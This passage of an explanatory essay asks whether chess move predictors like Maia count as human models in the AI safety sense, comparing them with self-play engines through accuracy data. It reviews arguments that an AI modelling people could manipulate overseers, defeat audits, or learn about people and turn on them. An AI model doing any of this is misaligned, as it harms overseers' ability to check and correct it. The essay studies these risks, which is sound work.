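# Does predicting human chess moves count as modeling humans, in the sense that matters for AI safety?

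## Move predictors and the worry about AI that models people

A move predictor is a neural network trained on records of human chess games to output the move a person is likely to play in a given position. A self-play engine is a chess program that learned only from games against itself and outputs the strongest move it can find. The two often share almost the same network design, so chess allows an unusually clean comparison between a system that learned from people and one that learned only from its task. The comparison matters outside chess because some AI safety researchers advise keeping knowledge of people out of very capable systems, arguing that a model of people is close to a means of manipulating them. Whether a move predictor already contains such a model is open to dispute.

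A self-play engine and a move predictor can choose different moves in the same position, as an old opening trap shows. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 d6 3.Bc4 Bg4 4.Nc3 g6 5.Nxe5, White has moved the knight that shielded the queen, so Black's bishop can take the queen. If it does, White gives check with a bishop, the black king has one square to go to, and White's other knight delivers checkmate. If Black captures the knight with a pawn instead, Black loses only a pawn. A self-play engine searches these continuations, finds the mate and rejects the capture of the queen. A move predictor set to a rating of 1500, about average on the large chess site Lichess, estimates what players at that level do. If most of them take the queen, a good predictor outputs that capture, and the prediction is correct even though the move allows a forced mate.

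McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) introduced Maia, the best-known move predictor, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. Earlier chess programs were designed to find the move a player should make, whereas Maia predicts the move a human at a given skill level will make. Later versions of Maia make it possible to compare the two within a single network. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) kept the board and the network fixed, changed only the rating they supplied, and collected positions in which the predicted move goes from a serious mistake at low ratings to the best move at high ones.

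### How a policy network learns

Maia and the self-play engines both use a policy network, a neural network that outputs a probability for every possible move. The input is the board written as numbers, with one group for each square recording which piece stands there. Layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights turn those numbers into one score per move. The program discards the illegal moves and rescales the remaining scores into probabilities. The top choice is the move with the largest probability.

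Training on human games goes position by position. Suppose a record shows that a player rated 1500 took the queen, and the untrained network gave that move a probability of 5%. The training program computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the move the person actually played, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. It repeats this over an enormous number of positions (the original Maia used 12 million games for each of nine rating bands). The penalty contains no term for whether the move was any good. If a share *q* of players choose each move in positions of some type, the average penalty is

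$$-\sum_a q_a \log p_a$$

and this is smallest when *p* equals *q* for every move *a*. So training pushes the network toward the real frequencies of human choices, mistakes included.

A table of past games could not replace the network, because most positions in real games occur only once, as the Maia team points out in Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess*. The network has to apply something it learned in training to positions nobody has met before. The dispute is mostly about what it learned, and whether that concerns people or only chess.

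A self-play engine such as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of DeepMind's AlphaZero, trains the same sort of network on different data. It begins with random weights and learns by playing against itself, without using any human moves. Before each move, a tree search explores continuations and picks a move that is usually better than the network's first guess. The policy network is then trained to predict the moves the search chose, while a second output, the value head, learns to predict who wins. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats. To build Maia, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's team took Leela's design, replaced the self-play games with human games from Lichess and left out the search, so a prediction is the network's immediate output for the board.

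### Ratings, win probabilities and accuracy

A rating is a number that estimates a player's strength from their results. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system. A player's rating rises after a win, and more so against a stronger opponent, and falls after a loss. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg described the site, the mean rating was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins roughly 75% of the time, according to *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024).

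A typical move predictor receives little information about a player beyond a rating, which does not record how the player wins. Two people rated 1500 can have opposite habits. The first Maia was nine separate networks, one per rating band. Tang and colleagues replaced them with one network that takes the rating as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, Maia-3. Training produces two lists of 128 numbers, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000, and every player in between is represented by a weighted mix of the two. A player rated 1500 is 70% of the first list plus 30% of the second. The network receives a mix for each player, along with the current board and the seven positions before it. It therefore predicts the move of a generic player at that rating rather than a particular person. *Matilda* (2026), which adds individual style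 on top of Maia-3, describes the Maia networks as capturing the population at a skill level.

Engines also put a number on how good a position is. A self-play engine's value head outputs the chances of a win, a draw and a loss directly. Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, traditionally gives its verdict in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and these make a poor scale for human mistakes because the same loss can be fatal or trivial. Lichess therefore converts a score of *c* centipawns into a percentage chance of winning:

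$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}-1\right)$$

The Maia work counts a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. Losing 300 centipawns in a level position is a blunder because it lowers that chance from 50% to about 25%, but losing 300 when 900 ahead isn't, because the chance drops only from about 96% to 90%. This scale already depends on human play, since McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg made the conversion by counting how often Lichess players went on to win from each score. A win probability would have no use between perfect players, because every position would be won, lost or drawn.

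Move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the predictor's top choice is the move the person played. Researchers measure it on games that the network did not train on. They usually skip the opening moves, which many players have memorized, and positions in which a player has less than 30 seconds left, where moves become close to random. Maia-3 reaches 57.1% on Lichess blitz games. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, reproduced this figure from the released network and call Maia-3 the strongest published predictor, though their own network is slightly more accurate on newer games.

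An accuracy of 57.1% can look unimpressive, and it is easy to misread. Suppose that 60 out of 100 players rated 1500 take the queen in the trap above and 40 take the knight. A predictor that knew these proportions exactly would still have to name one move, and it would be right 60 times. Even the same person may choose differently when a position comes up again. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, object to the measure because it penalises this natural variance. Some of the gap between 57.1% and 100% therefore comes from variation in human choices, and no improvement to the network would close that part. A correct prediction can also mislead. When one player captures a piece and the only sensible reply is to recapture, knowledge of chess is enough to predict the move.

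### Why some researchers want AI that knows little about people

The safety argument is about systems far more general than any chess program. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant use "human models" to mean learned models of what people want, and also models that imitate other aspects of how people think or behave. They ask for more work on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities across many domains) that does without such models. Their concern most relevant to chess is manipulation, since a system with a good psychological model of people can infer which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. A modest bug in a system built to model people could therefore produce one that manipulates them. They also worry that human models weaken oversight, because a person overseeing a system learns less from finding its output convincing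 if the system has learned what people find convincing. Kumar and Garrabrant present these as reasons for caution, not as decisive arguments.

Read literally, the definition of a human model covers move predictors, because they imitate human behaviour, including mistakes. But a network that outputs only chess moves cannot persuade anyone of anything, and it has no overseer to deceive. Calling it a human model therefore settles little by itself, and people who accept every published accuracy figure can still disagree about what kind of thing the network is.

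### Two views of the same network

On the statistical view, a move predictor learns only which moves tend to be played in which positions, and nothing about people that matters for safety. It takes in a position and player ratings and outputs move frequencies. The same training would work just as well on games played by badly built machines, and nobody would then say that the network understood minds.

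The strongest evidence for this view comes from inside the network. Jiao and colleagues looked at positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low rating and the best move at a high one, and tested whether the network had lost information about the board at the low setting. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations to test what information those activations carry, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes worked about as well at the lowest rating as at the highest, so the network keeps this information even when it predicts a beginner's blunder. A beginner who leaves a piece hanging, by contrast, may never have noticed the threat. Because the same error may have different causes, Jiao and colleagues warn that novice-like errors alone do not show that a simulation reflects what a novice knows. However, the probes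 covered features of the current board and not plans several moves deep, and people also overlook threats they know how to spot. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that the network copies a beginner's ignorance, but weaker evidence on whether it captures a beginner's lapses.

On the cognitive view, a move predictor is a small but real model of how people think and where they fail. The best argument for this view is that the Maia team's networks could predict play at each rating level, including many of the specific mistakes. This surprised the team, who concluded that there is such a thing as an "1100-rated style". If weak players were just strong players who blundered at random more often, a network could have learned how often players rated 1100 go wrong, but not where or with which move. Human error in chess therefore has a structure, and the networks have learned some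 of it. That structure is not in the rules of chess or in games of self-play, so it seems to be information about people.

Work on time pressure gives similar evidence. Dziwniel and Lu gave their network the players' clocks, and its moves got worse as time ran out, much as people's do. When they gave it the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, it blundered less. But they write that their results describe models fitted to Lichess data "rather than human behavior itself". Others who build these networks are less cautious. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, places move prediction at the intersection of cognitive modelling and machine learning, and *Amadeus* (2026) has the subtitle *When Models of People Meet*. These descriptions are mainly evidence of how researchers in the field talk about their work.

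The disagreement matters because a safety rule against human models has to either cover move predictors like Maia or exempt them. If the statistical view is right, a rule that covers Maia restricts a harmless record of habits, and would probably restrict much other useful software too. If the cognitive view is right, Maia is an early and easily built example of the ingredient that Kumar and Garrabrant fear, learned only from lists of moves. It is also possible that the network has learned something about people that is of no use for steering them. It helps to split the problem into three questions. What does a move predictor capture about people beyond what a strong player could work out from the board? What does that information allow a system to do to a person, at the chessboard or away from it? What would a safety rule have to forbid to prevent that?

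## Proposals to build AI without human models

In 2019, most plans for safe artificial general intelligence had the system learn human values from what people say, do or approve of, because those values are hard to write down. That year Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for more work on systems that never learn about human values or behavior. Other researchers have proposed similar restrictions but draw the line in different places. A chess network like Maia breaks some of their rules and arguably satisfies others.

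### What counts as a human model

The definition in *Thoughts on Human Models* covers imitation of human behaviour even when nobody is trying to capture preferences, and therefore includes Maia. It sets no minimum on how much of human life a model has to cover, so it would also include a phone keyboard that guesses the next word. Kumar and Garrabrant remark that imitation usually serves to satisfy human preferences in the end, which isn't true of Maia, but their definition doesn't require it.

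They then narrow the idea by separating what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to evaluate it, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited information and little time. They place human models with the procedures, and their example is an accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. A move predictor such as Maia is closer to that example than its subject suggests, because a move in a blitz game is also what looked good to someone with little time. But it covers almost nothing that an overseer might have to judge, whereas a general model of approval covers all of it.

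### Why knowledge of people could make a system less safe

Their longest argument is about audits. Suppose engineers ask a powerful AI system to design mass transit for a new city. They test it on invented city data, and it returns sensible-looking designs, with metrics and arguments in their favour. If the system knows about transit but nothing about people, a design that looks good is probably good, because the system could make a bad design look good only by accident. A system that has also learned what people approve of could use that knowledge to produce a design that only looks good, which may be easier than producing a good one.

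Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 60% of a system's designs are good, and every good design looks good. If bad designs look good by accident 10% of the time, engineers can be about 94% sure that a good-looking design is good (0.60 out of 0.64). If the system's knowledge of people makes bad designs look good 80% of the time, the same inspection leaves them only 65% sure (0.60 out of 0.92), because their judgement is no longer independent of what they are judging.

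Leaving out human models does not fully remove the problem. If engineers rebuild the system each time they notice a flaw, they end up selecting for designs whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when somebody rebuilds the system, whereas a system that models people is under it constantly.

A move predictor has the audit problem on a small scale. Suppose a player rated 1500 reviews the moves of a network trained on games by players with the same rating. In the opening trap described earlier, the network takes the queen, and the reviewer approves because they would have done the same. The approval is good evidence that the network plays like people of the reviewer's strength, but almost no evidence that the move is sound. The audit fails without any deception, because the network and the reviewer have the same blind spots. Approval of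 a self-play engine's move is better evidence that the move is sound, because the engine did not learn from people like the reviewer.

The argument about bugs assumes that the theory is right but the implementation is wrong. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine all possible systems arranged by how much they resemble the intended design. They want every system near that design to be safe, because the first one built may be slightly off. Knowledge of people makes the nearby systems more dangerous. If a programmer flips the sign of an objective, a puzzle solver fails at puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy human preferences may work against them. Similarly, a system that predicts how its overseer will react is close to dangerous systems, though one that manipulates the overseer also needs a goal and some way to act on it.

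If a poorly secured system accurately encodes people's values and works to satisfy them, an outsider can extort concessions by threatening those values, even without a flipped sign. Maia cannot be extorted this way because it has no goals that anyone could threaten.

Two further concerns arise mainly for models detailed enough to resemble a person. The first is that such a model might be able to suffer, so a developer could mistreat it without knowing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this mind crime. The second is that a system may develop parts that behave like agents with their own goals, because predicting people who pursue goals can turn into a search through possible agents that pursue goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling increases this second risk only slightly.

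### Why human models are hard to avoid

When the post appeared, nearly all practical engineering work on safety involved human models. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and in recursive reward modelling a system learns its goal from human feedback. Work on limiting a system's side effects or confining it to a sealed environment does not rely on human models. But limits on side effects make most sense for systems that act in the real world, and those systems will probably need to know about people anyway.

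The difficulty most relevant to chess is what Kumar and Garrabrant call implicit human models. Even a task that seems to have nothing to do with people contains information about whoever set it. A transit system's specification reveals something about its passengers, and an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. Similarly, a self-play chess engine learns a game that people invented and revised over centuries. A capable enough system might infer from the rules that the game's inventors liked contests of a certain length and complexity, though that would be a very thin model of them. Humans influence such an engine only through the rules, whereas Maia is trained to reproduce human choices.

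Usefulness is the other large obstacle. If a system could prove any theorem or manufacture anything to atomic precision but knew nothing about what people want, somebody would still have to turn vague human wishes into exact tasks for it, and exact specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Modelling people may also be the best way to do many jobs well. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made the objection in terms of information. He argued that each bit about what people want halves the set of behaviours a system might choose from, so the most useful system is the one that has, and correctly interprets, the most bits. Such a system would understand people very well, and withholding those bits would limit how useful it could be.

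Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether modelling people is a good idea, then do it very well or not at all. This is reasonable advice for a general system, but it gives little help with a program that models people rather well in one narrow domain such as chess. They also suggest steering research toward methods less likely to produce human models by default, such as training in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. The field went the other way, and the large language models that now dominate AI learned from enormous amounts of human text.

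### A whitelist for models of minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a less restrictive design in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*. The AI would understand objects and technology extremely well but would not model minds in more detail than a whitelisted class of models allows. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and the behaviourists were psychologists who avoided talk of inner mental life. Yudkowsky hoped the restriction would prevent the AI from manipulating its programmers, from creating beings that can suffer, whether as models of people or inside its own processing, and from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilisations. He also hoped it would make self-improvement somewhat less accessible to the AI.

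Maia is more likely to be allowed under a whitelist. Yudkowsky's design needs a class of human models that is clearly not sentient, and a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that people partly affect. Chess games are partly affected by people, so an AI with this design should set off the detector if it began predicting human moves. Its designers could then decide to permit it, since a list of move probabilities seems a poor tool for manipulating a programmer. Giving that permission would be easier than monitoring many such cases. Yudkowsky concedes that if the AI kept opening new domains of human modelling, perhaps one every second, human monitors would have to check each one by hand.

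In a sceptical comment under the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote that he thought the idea too improbable to deserve work until more urgent problems ran out. He said it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of efficacy for the sake of safety, and he could see it happening only if the world became very well coordinated and all reasonable approaches to control had failed. He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine developers who can more or less control an AI but lose control because it starts thinking about people. He thought a bug like that would suggest something deeply wrong that would cause harm some other way.

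Christiano's concern about what developers would give up by avoiding human models looks well founded, given what they have since chosen to train on. His other reason for doubt depends on how control fails. If it fails through one deep flaw, withholding information about people from the AI only delays the problem. If it fails through ordinary implementation mistakes, as Kumar and Garrabrant suppose, then the information the faulty system has matters a good deal.

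### Restricting the subject matter

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, also an alignment researcher, proposed STEM AI, which would be trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would use transparency tools, which inspect what a network computes, to check that it never models anything outside these subjects. Without a complex model of human behaviour, it should be much worse at tricking people.

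Hubinger did not think the sandbox was enough. He expected that the best possible solver of such problems would still have goals at odds with people's. A model that considers only the sandbox could also build other models that take the outside world into account. He wanted developers either to stop the trained model from running its own search for ways to reach goals, or to limit that search to the immediate step. He hoped that the absence of human models would make both easier, because modelling an agent such as a person makes a system more likely to become agent-like itself. STEM AI might still pay for itself through advances in, say, protein folding. But it could not help align AI with people, which requires thinking about people, so it might speed up technology without making later AI systems safer.

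Self-play chess would pass Hubinger's test because it is an abstract problem with exact rules. Maia would fail because its training data is a record of moves people played, and inspecting the model afterwards would not change that.

An AI may learn about people even if its training data excludes them. Christiano considered a related idea in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (June 2021). He asked whether hiding information about humans would lead an AI to answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a human would say. He expected some information to leak, because human artifacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Training an AI to answer human questions also gives it enough information to infer how humans see the world. He compared the approach to security through obscurity, since safety would depend on keeping a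 fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He preferred methods that work even when the AI has a good model of people, but said he might return to hiding information if other approaches failed.

### Garrabrant and Shah on telling the difference

By February 2021, when he spoke with Shah, Garrabrant had changed his main reason for avoiding human models. Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript of their conversation, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. The 2019 post had described human modelling as close to manipulation in the space of possible designs. Garrabrant now measured closeness by how hard it is to tell, from looking inside a system, whether it is doing the intended thing or something importantly different. He still thought that a system that models people might slip into manipulating them, but this was no longer his main worry.

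Garrabrant argued that if developers forbid all thinking about people, an inspector has to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about humans, and he guessed that 20 years of serious effort might make this possible. If developers allow models of people, the inspector has to distinguish a system that models its overseer for legitimate reasons from one that does so to manipulate it, and he saw no hope of that. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight but agreed that it gets harder as the permitted behaviour comes closer to manipulation.

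On this argument, even a harmless human model can be objectionable because it makes a system harder to check. An inspector who finds a representation of human chess mistakes inside a general system has to work out what it is for. If the rule is that the system contains no models of people, the inspector can reject it without working that out. The argument has little force against Maia as a stand-alone program, which has no other cognition to confuse with its chess, but more against a general system that has learned to predict human chess moves as Maia does.

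#### What an inspector would measure

Garrabrant suggested that the test might resemble a check for mutual information, a quantity that says how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables *X* and *Y* it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

and it equals zero when they are independent. Training on human games raises this quantity directly. Let *A* be the move a person plays, *N* the probabilities the network outputs, and *L* the average training penalty from the previous section. The penalty can never fall below the uncertainty about *A* that remains once *N* is known, so

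$$I(A;N)\ge H(A)-L$$

where *H*(*A*) is the uncertainty about the move before anyone sees the output. Each reduction in the penalty therefore raises the minimum amount of information that the network's output carries about human choices.

A self-play engine's output also carries information about human choices, because people often find the good move, so raw mutual information does not distinguish the two kinds of network. Donald Hobson, an audience member, proposed conditioning on physics and other background facts, which in chess would mean discounting whatever follows from the rules. Garrabrant said he did not intend mutual information as the actual criterion, and he suspected that the right concept, something like "logical mutual information", had not been invented yet.

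In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner raised the further problem that mutual information needs an underlying probability distribution. A commenter under *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* explained that this is awkward because measuring how much a system has absorbed about humans would require repeating its training in worlds where humans are different. Chess comes unusually close to allowing this. The Maia team trained the same design on nine rating bands, in effect nine populations that play differently, and got nine different predictors. Self-play training would produce the same system whichever population was using Lichess, apart from random variation between runs.

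#### Does the task matter more than the teacher?

Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans. His main claim was that a system's score depends primarily on its task and much less on the source of its training feedback. His example was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), in which people with AI helpers break down and answer questions, a model learns to imitate the team, and that model becomes the helper in the next round. Shah argued that developers could use IDA to build a superb physics system that knows little about humans, even though humans supplied the training.

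Garrabrant replied that people in IDA give answers but also oversee how the system reaches its own, and that this feedback on process carries a lot of information about them. Shah accepted the point for physics, where he thought process feedback might increase the information about humans tenfold, a number he said he had made up. He thought it might add 1% for sales or marketing, because that work already involves a lot of information about people. At the end, he said he had begun the conversation with a stronger claim.

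By Shah's rule Maia ranks above a self-play engine, since its entire task is to imitate people. How far above is less obvious. If the scale measures the share of a system's knowledge that concerns people, Maia might rank quite high, and if it measures the amount, a general system that writes advertising would dwarf it. (One commenter suggested a "narrow" simulation of people, which would make some such limit deliberate.)

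An audience member asked Garrabrant how anyone could build an AI without human models, when the usual method is to feed a network something like all the videos on YouTube. Garrabrant answered that a Go program can do without human models, and that methods similar to self-play might extend to mathematics or physics. Shah added that this would have to happen in a simulated environment. A chess engine can learn through self-play in simulation because a short program can determine every legal move and every result. Garrabrant said he did not know how to get from such systems to something like reliable brain scanning.

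Go programs also provide an example that qualifies Shah's claim about tasks, but doesn't refute it, since he claimed only that the task is the primary influence. DeepMind's first AlphaGo learned partly from games between human experts, while its successor AlphaGo Zero used none. Both had the task of winning at Go, so the difference in data changed how much human play went into the program even though the task stayed the same.

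#### Two kinds of risk

The two men agreed that each approach has its own danger. A system that learns to reason without human guidance has to discover how through something like a long evolution, and its methods may be alien and hard to understand. A system that learns reasoning from people is more familiar, but it also acquires the knowledge of people that makes deception hard to rule out. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk is larger, and he wanted researchers to work on both approaches because neither satisfied him.

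Shah mostly accepted the case for STEM AI when the system is only somewhat smarter than people, because it cannot successfully betray its overseers without modelling them, which it has never learned to do. He was far more afraid of the same design at much higher levels of intelligence. If the system has goals, it will probably seek resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could then learn about them very quickly and turn on them. Shah hoped that with IDA, developers would at least have instilled the intention to help. Garrabrant answered that he did not want anyone to rely on STEM AI forever, and conceded that in a sense it postpones the problem.

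This worry does not apply to a chess engine, however strong, as long as its training rewards only what happens on the board. But it shows a weakness in defining safety by what a system currently knows, because ignorance of people is a safeguard only while the system has no way to learn about them and no reason to.

Garrabrant and Shah did not agree. Shah thought plans based on IDA were more than a hundred times as likely to work, and said he would not put resources into avoiding human models. But he thought it was worth pushing AI toward tasks such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which in practice is close to part of what Garrabrant wanted.

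### Later versions of the restriction

In 2022, Yudkowsky returned to the idea with a stricter wording, in a list of principles for a limited AI that he wrote as part of a fiction project. *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* describes the story's setting as a world that has plans for such an AI in case of emergency. Yudkowsky had mentioned in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he was writing the list, and a reader later reposted it as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. *Corrigibility* means, roughly, that an AI accepts correction from its operators. One principle, called behaviorism, is that the AI "shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail". Another, called domaining, would have it learn only what its task requires and keep separate fields of knowledge apart, so that it never thinks about its operators while designing a molecular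 machine.

This wording replaces the whitelist with a standard of accuracy, which makes it harder to say whether the rule excludes Maia. Maia predicts human moves far better than chance, but it is unclear whether that amounts to modelling minds in detail. Yudkowsky's reasons concern much more extreme cases. An AI that reasons about hostile superintelligences might conclude that one of them has trapped it in a simulation and try to please its captor, and an AI that simulates minds in detail might create ones that can suffer. Refusing to model minds at all would avoid both dangers, and he seems to value the rule partly because it is broad enough to prevent others that nobody has listed.

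Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose restricting agency rather than human models. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they trace the main danger to an AI system's ability to plan, act and pursue goals on its own, and they describe an alternative without that ability, called Scientist AI. Under a rule against agency, Maia would raise no concern however well it modeled people, because it pursues no goal and only outputs probabilities for the next move.

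## How much of move prediction is knowledge of people

A figure like Maia-3's 57.1% reflects both what the network learned about chess and what it learned about people, in unknown proportions. Some correct predictions, such as an obvious recapture, require only knowledge of chess, while others, such as the capture of the queen in the opening trap, depend on knowing which mistakes people make.

An obvious way to estimate how much of move prediction is knowledge of people is to test how well a program that has never seen a human game predicts human moves. In their first experiment, Maia's developers compared such programs with Maia, which was trained on human games. Later groups have repeated the comparison with better networks of both kinds.

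### Nine networks and two engines

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained each Maia network on 12 million Lichess games from a single rating band. The bands were 100 points wide, from 1100 to 1900, and both players in a game had to fall in the same band. For testing, they drew 10,000 games per band from December 2019, a month they had kept out of training. Excluding opening moves and moves made in time trouble left about 500,000 positions in each test set. They ran every program on all nine sets, which showed how its accuracy changed with the strength of the players it was predicting.

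For comparison, they used 15 versions of Stockfish, limited to searching between 1 and 15 single moves ahead. The versions matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and every version predicted strong players better than weak ones. The versions that searched deepest were the best predictors at almost every rating, even though they play far better than weak players do. This is evidence that weak players don't simply play like strong ones who look less far ahead. Chess sites limit how far engines search to give people a chance of beating them, and an engine weakened this way may lose about as often as a beginner while playing different moves.

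The team also tested eight versions of Leela, the self-play engine, taken from different points in its training. The strongest matched up to 46% of the players' moves. Leela's accuracy barely changed with the players' ratings. For example, one version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

The Maia networks predicted human moves better than the engines did. Each was most accurate on players close to its training band, usually one band higher, and less accurate on players rated further above or below. Peak accuracy was 50.8% for the 1100 network and 52.9% for the 1900 network. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, reached 46%, matching the best result of any engine on any group. If the networks had learned only chess, or only habits that all players share, we would not expect the peak to follow the training band. But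 rating-specific knowledge accounted for only about five percentage points of accuracy between the ends of the scale.

### Accuracy since 2020

The most widely used test set now comes from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Allie, a network that treats a chess game as a language model treats text, with moves in place of words. The test set has 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games played in 2022, with the same exclusions, sampled so that weak and strong players count about equally. Monroe and colleagues used it in May 2026 to compare Maia-3 with its predecessors. All the results have a margin of error of about 0.1 points.

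| Predictor | Training data | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest version | Lichess blitz games, 2023–2025 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, small version | same | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Allie with search | Lichess blitz games, 2022 | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | same | 355 million | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | general text | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | Lichess games, 2013–2023 | 23 million | 52.0% |
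| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | Lichess games up to 2019 | 92 million over nine networks | 51.6% |

Figures from other test sets do not belong in this table. Maia-2, for example, scores 53.25% in its developers' own evaluation and 52.0% here. Tarun Kumar S reports 55.2% for Otter and compares it with Maia-2's published 53.25%, so Otter's two-point lead doesn't come from a direct test of the two models.

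Unlike the other models, GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, was not trained specifically to play chess, as far as Zhang and colleagues knew. They gave it each game so far in standard notation and let it continue the text, and it predicted human moves better than Maia-2, a network built for the purpose. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-3.5, because it sees the earlier moves while Maia-2 sees only the current board, and it may have seen a great many games in training. Still, it is a clear case of what Kumar and Garrabrant worried about when they asked for training methods less likely to produce human models by default. GPT-3.5 learned to predict human chess moves from training on human text, although its developers had no particular interest in chess.

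### Subtracting what chess explains

Comparing Maia with Leela, which learned through self-play, suggests a simple argument. On players rated 1900, the best Maia network matched 52.9% of moves and the best Leela 46.0%. Leela learned nothing from people, so it matches their moves through knowledge of chess alone. Only the other seven points, about an eighth of Maia's success, can be specific to people. Someone who holds the statistical view can take this as good news, since most of Maia's score owes nothing to human data.

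The argument is right that the baseline matters, because without it, 53% accuracy would suggest that the network has learned a great deal about human players. But the seven-point difference is a poor estimate of how much it has learned about people, for several reasons, some of which make the estimate too high and others too low.

The gap between Maia-2 and Leela in predicting human moves shrinks as players get stronger. Tang and colleagues compared Maia-2 with three versions of Leela. For players rated up to 1600, Maia-2 matched 51.7% of moves and the best Leela matched 40.5%, a gap of 11 percentage points. The gap was about 10 points between 1600 and 2000, and 5 points above 2000. This is roughly what we would expect if the gap measures knowledge of people, because strong players more often play the move an engine would choose, which leaves less for human data to explain.

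Maia-2 is no longer the best predictor, though, and later models have improved most on strong players. *Matilda* gives accuracy figures for Maia-2 and Maia-3 on the same rapid games. Maia-3 is 3.4 points more accurate for players rated 900 to 1200 and 9.2 points more accurate for those rated 2500 to 2800. Part of the small gap at the top was therefore a weakness of Maia-2.

Newer networks still show the pattern. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) ran a recent Leela network without search. On Allie's blitz benchmark, Leela matched 41.3% of moves and Allie 56.4%, a gap of 15 points. (Allie's score is slightly higher than in the table above, probably because the evaluations differ in some detail.) On over-the-board games from 2020 to 2024, Leela matched 47.7% and Allie 55.7%, a gap of 8 points. Human data therefore adds about twice as many percentage points of accuracy on online blitz as on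 these games, although the two sets differ in more than the strength of the players.

#### Why subtraction misleads

Leela's 46% is one engine's score, not the most that knowledge of chess could achieve. Strong engines often choose different moves. In the 2020 experiment, the strongest Leela and the deepest Stockfish chose the same move only 47% of the time. A program that combined several engines, or that favoured recaptures and other obvious moves, might predict people better than any single engine without training on human games. In this respect, the subtraction overstates how much of move prediction is knowledge of people.

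There is a larger error in the other direction. Subtracting one accuracy from another assumes that Maia gets right everything Leela gets right, plus a bit more. The two networks chose the same move in 63% of positions. In the other 37% they chose different moves, and the player can have played at most one of them. Let *m* be the share of positions where only Maia is right and *l* the share where only Leela is right. Then

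$$m - l = 52.9 - 46.0 = 6.9, \qquad m + l \le 37$$

so *m* lies somewhere between about 7% and 22%. (This treats the 63%, which covers all nine test sets, as if it held for players rated 1900.) Maia may thus have succeeded where Leela failed in more than a fifth of all positions, while failing in up to 15% where Leela succeeded. The seven points are a net figure, and the number of moves on which human data made the difference could be three times as large.

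An engine can predict human moves only because people are trying to win. Someone who uses Leela to guess a human move assumes that the player wants to checkmate the other king and is reasonably good at working out how. This is a fact about people, but it holds for nearly every player on Lichess and wouldn't help anyone manipulate them, so it seems fair to count it as knowledge of chess.

#### What the networks share

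The Maia networks match each other's moves much more often than they match the moves of actual players. Networks trained on players 200 rating points apart choose the same move 77% to 79% of the time, and the 1100 and 1900 networks do so 65% of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg concluded that the Maia predictions seem to occupy a distinct "subspace", because every pair of Maia networks matched more often than any Maia network matched an engine.

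The 1900 network, which predicts the moves of 1900-rated players, picks the same move as the strongest version of Leela, a self-play engine, 63% of the time. That is almost as often as it matches the 1100 network, which predicts the moves of weaker players. All three networks choose many of the same ordinary moves.

Not all of the disagreement between Maia networks reflects differences between players. Tang and colleagues found that the separate networks were volatile. One might predict the right move, the network for the next rating band a terrible mistake, and the one after that the right move again, which is not how people improve. In Maia-2's single network, changing the player's rating while holding the opponent's fixed changed the predicted move at most 22% of the time, whereas the separate 1100 and 1900 networks disagreed 35% of the time. Some of that 35% is probably noise from training.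 Most of what move predictors learn from people is probably common to players of all ratings, and a smaller part varies with skill.

#### Adding human data to a frozen engine

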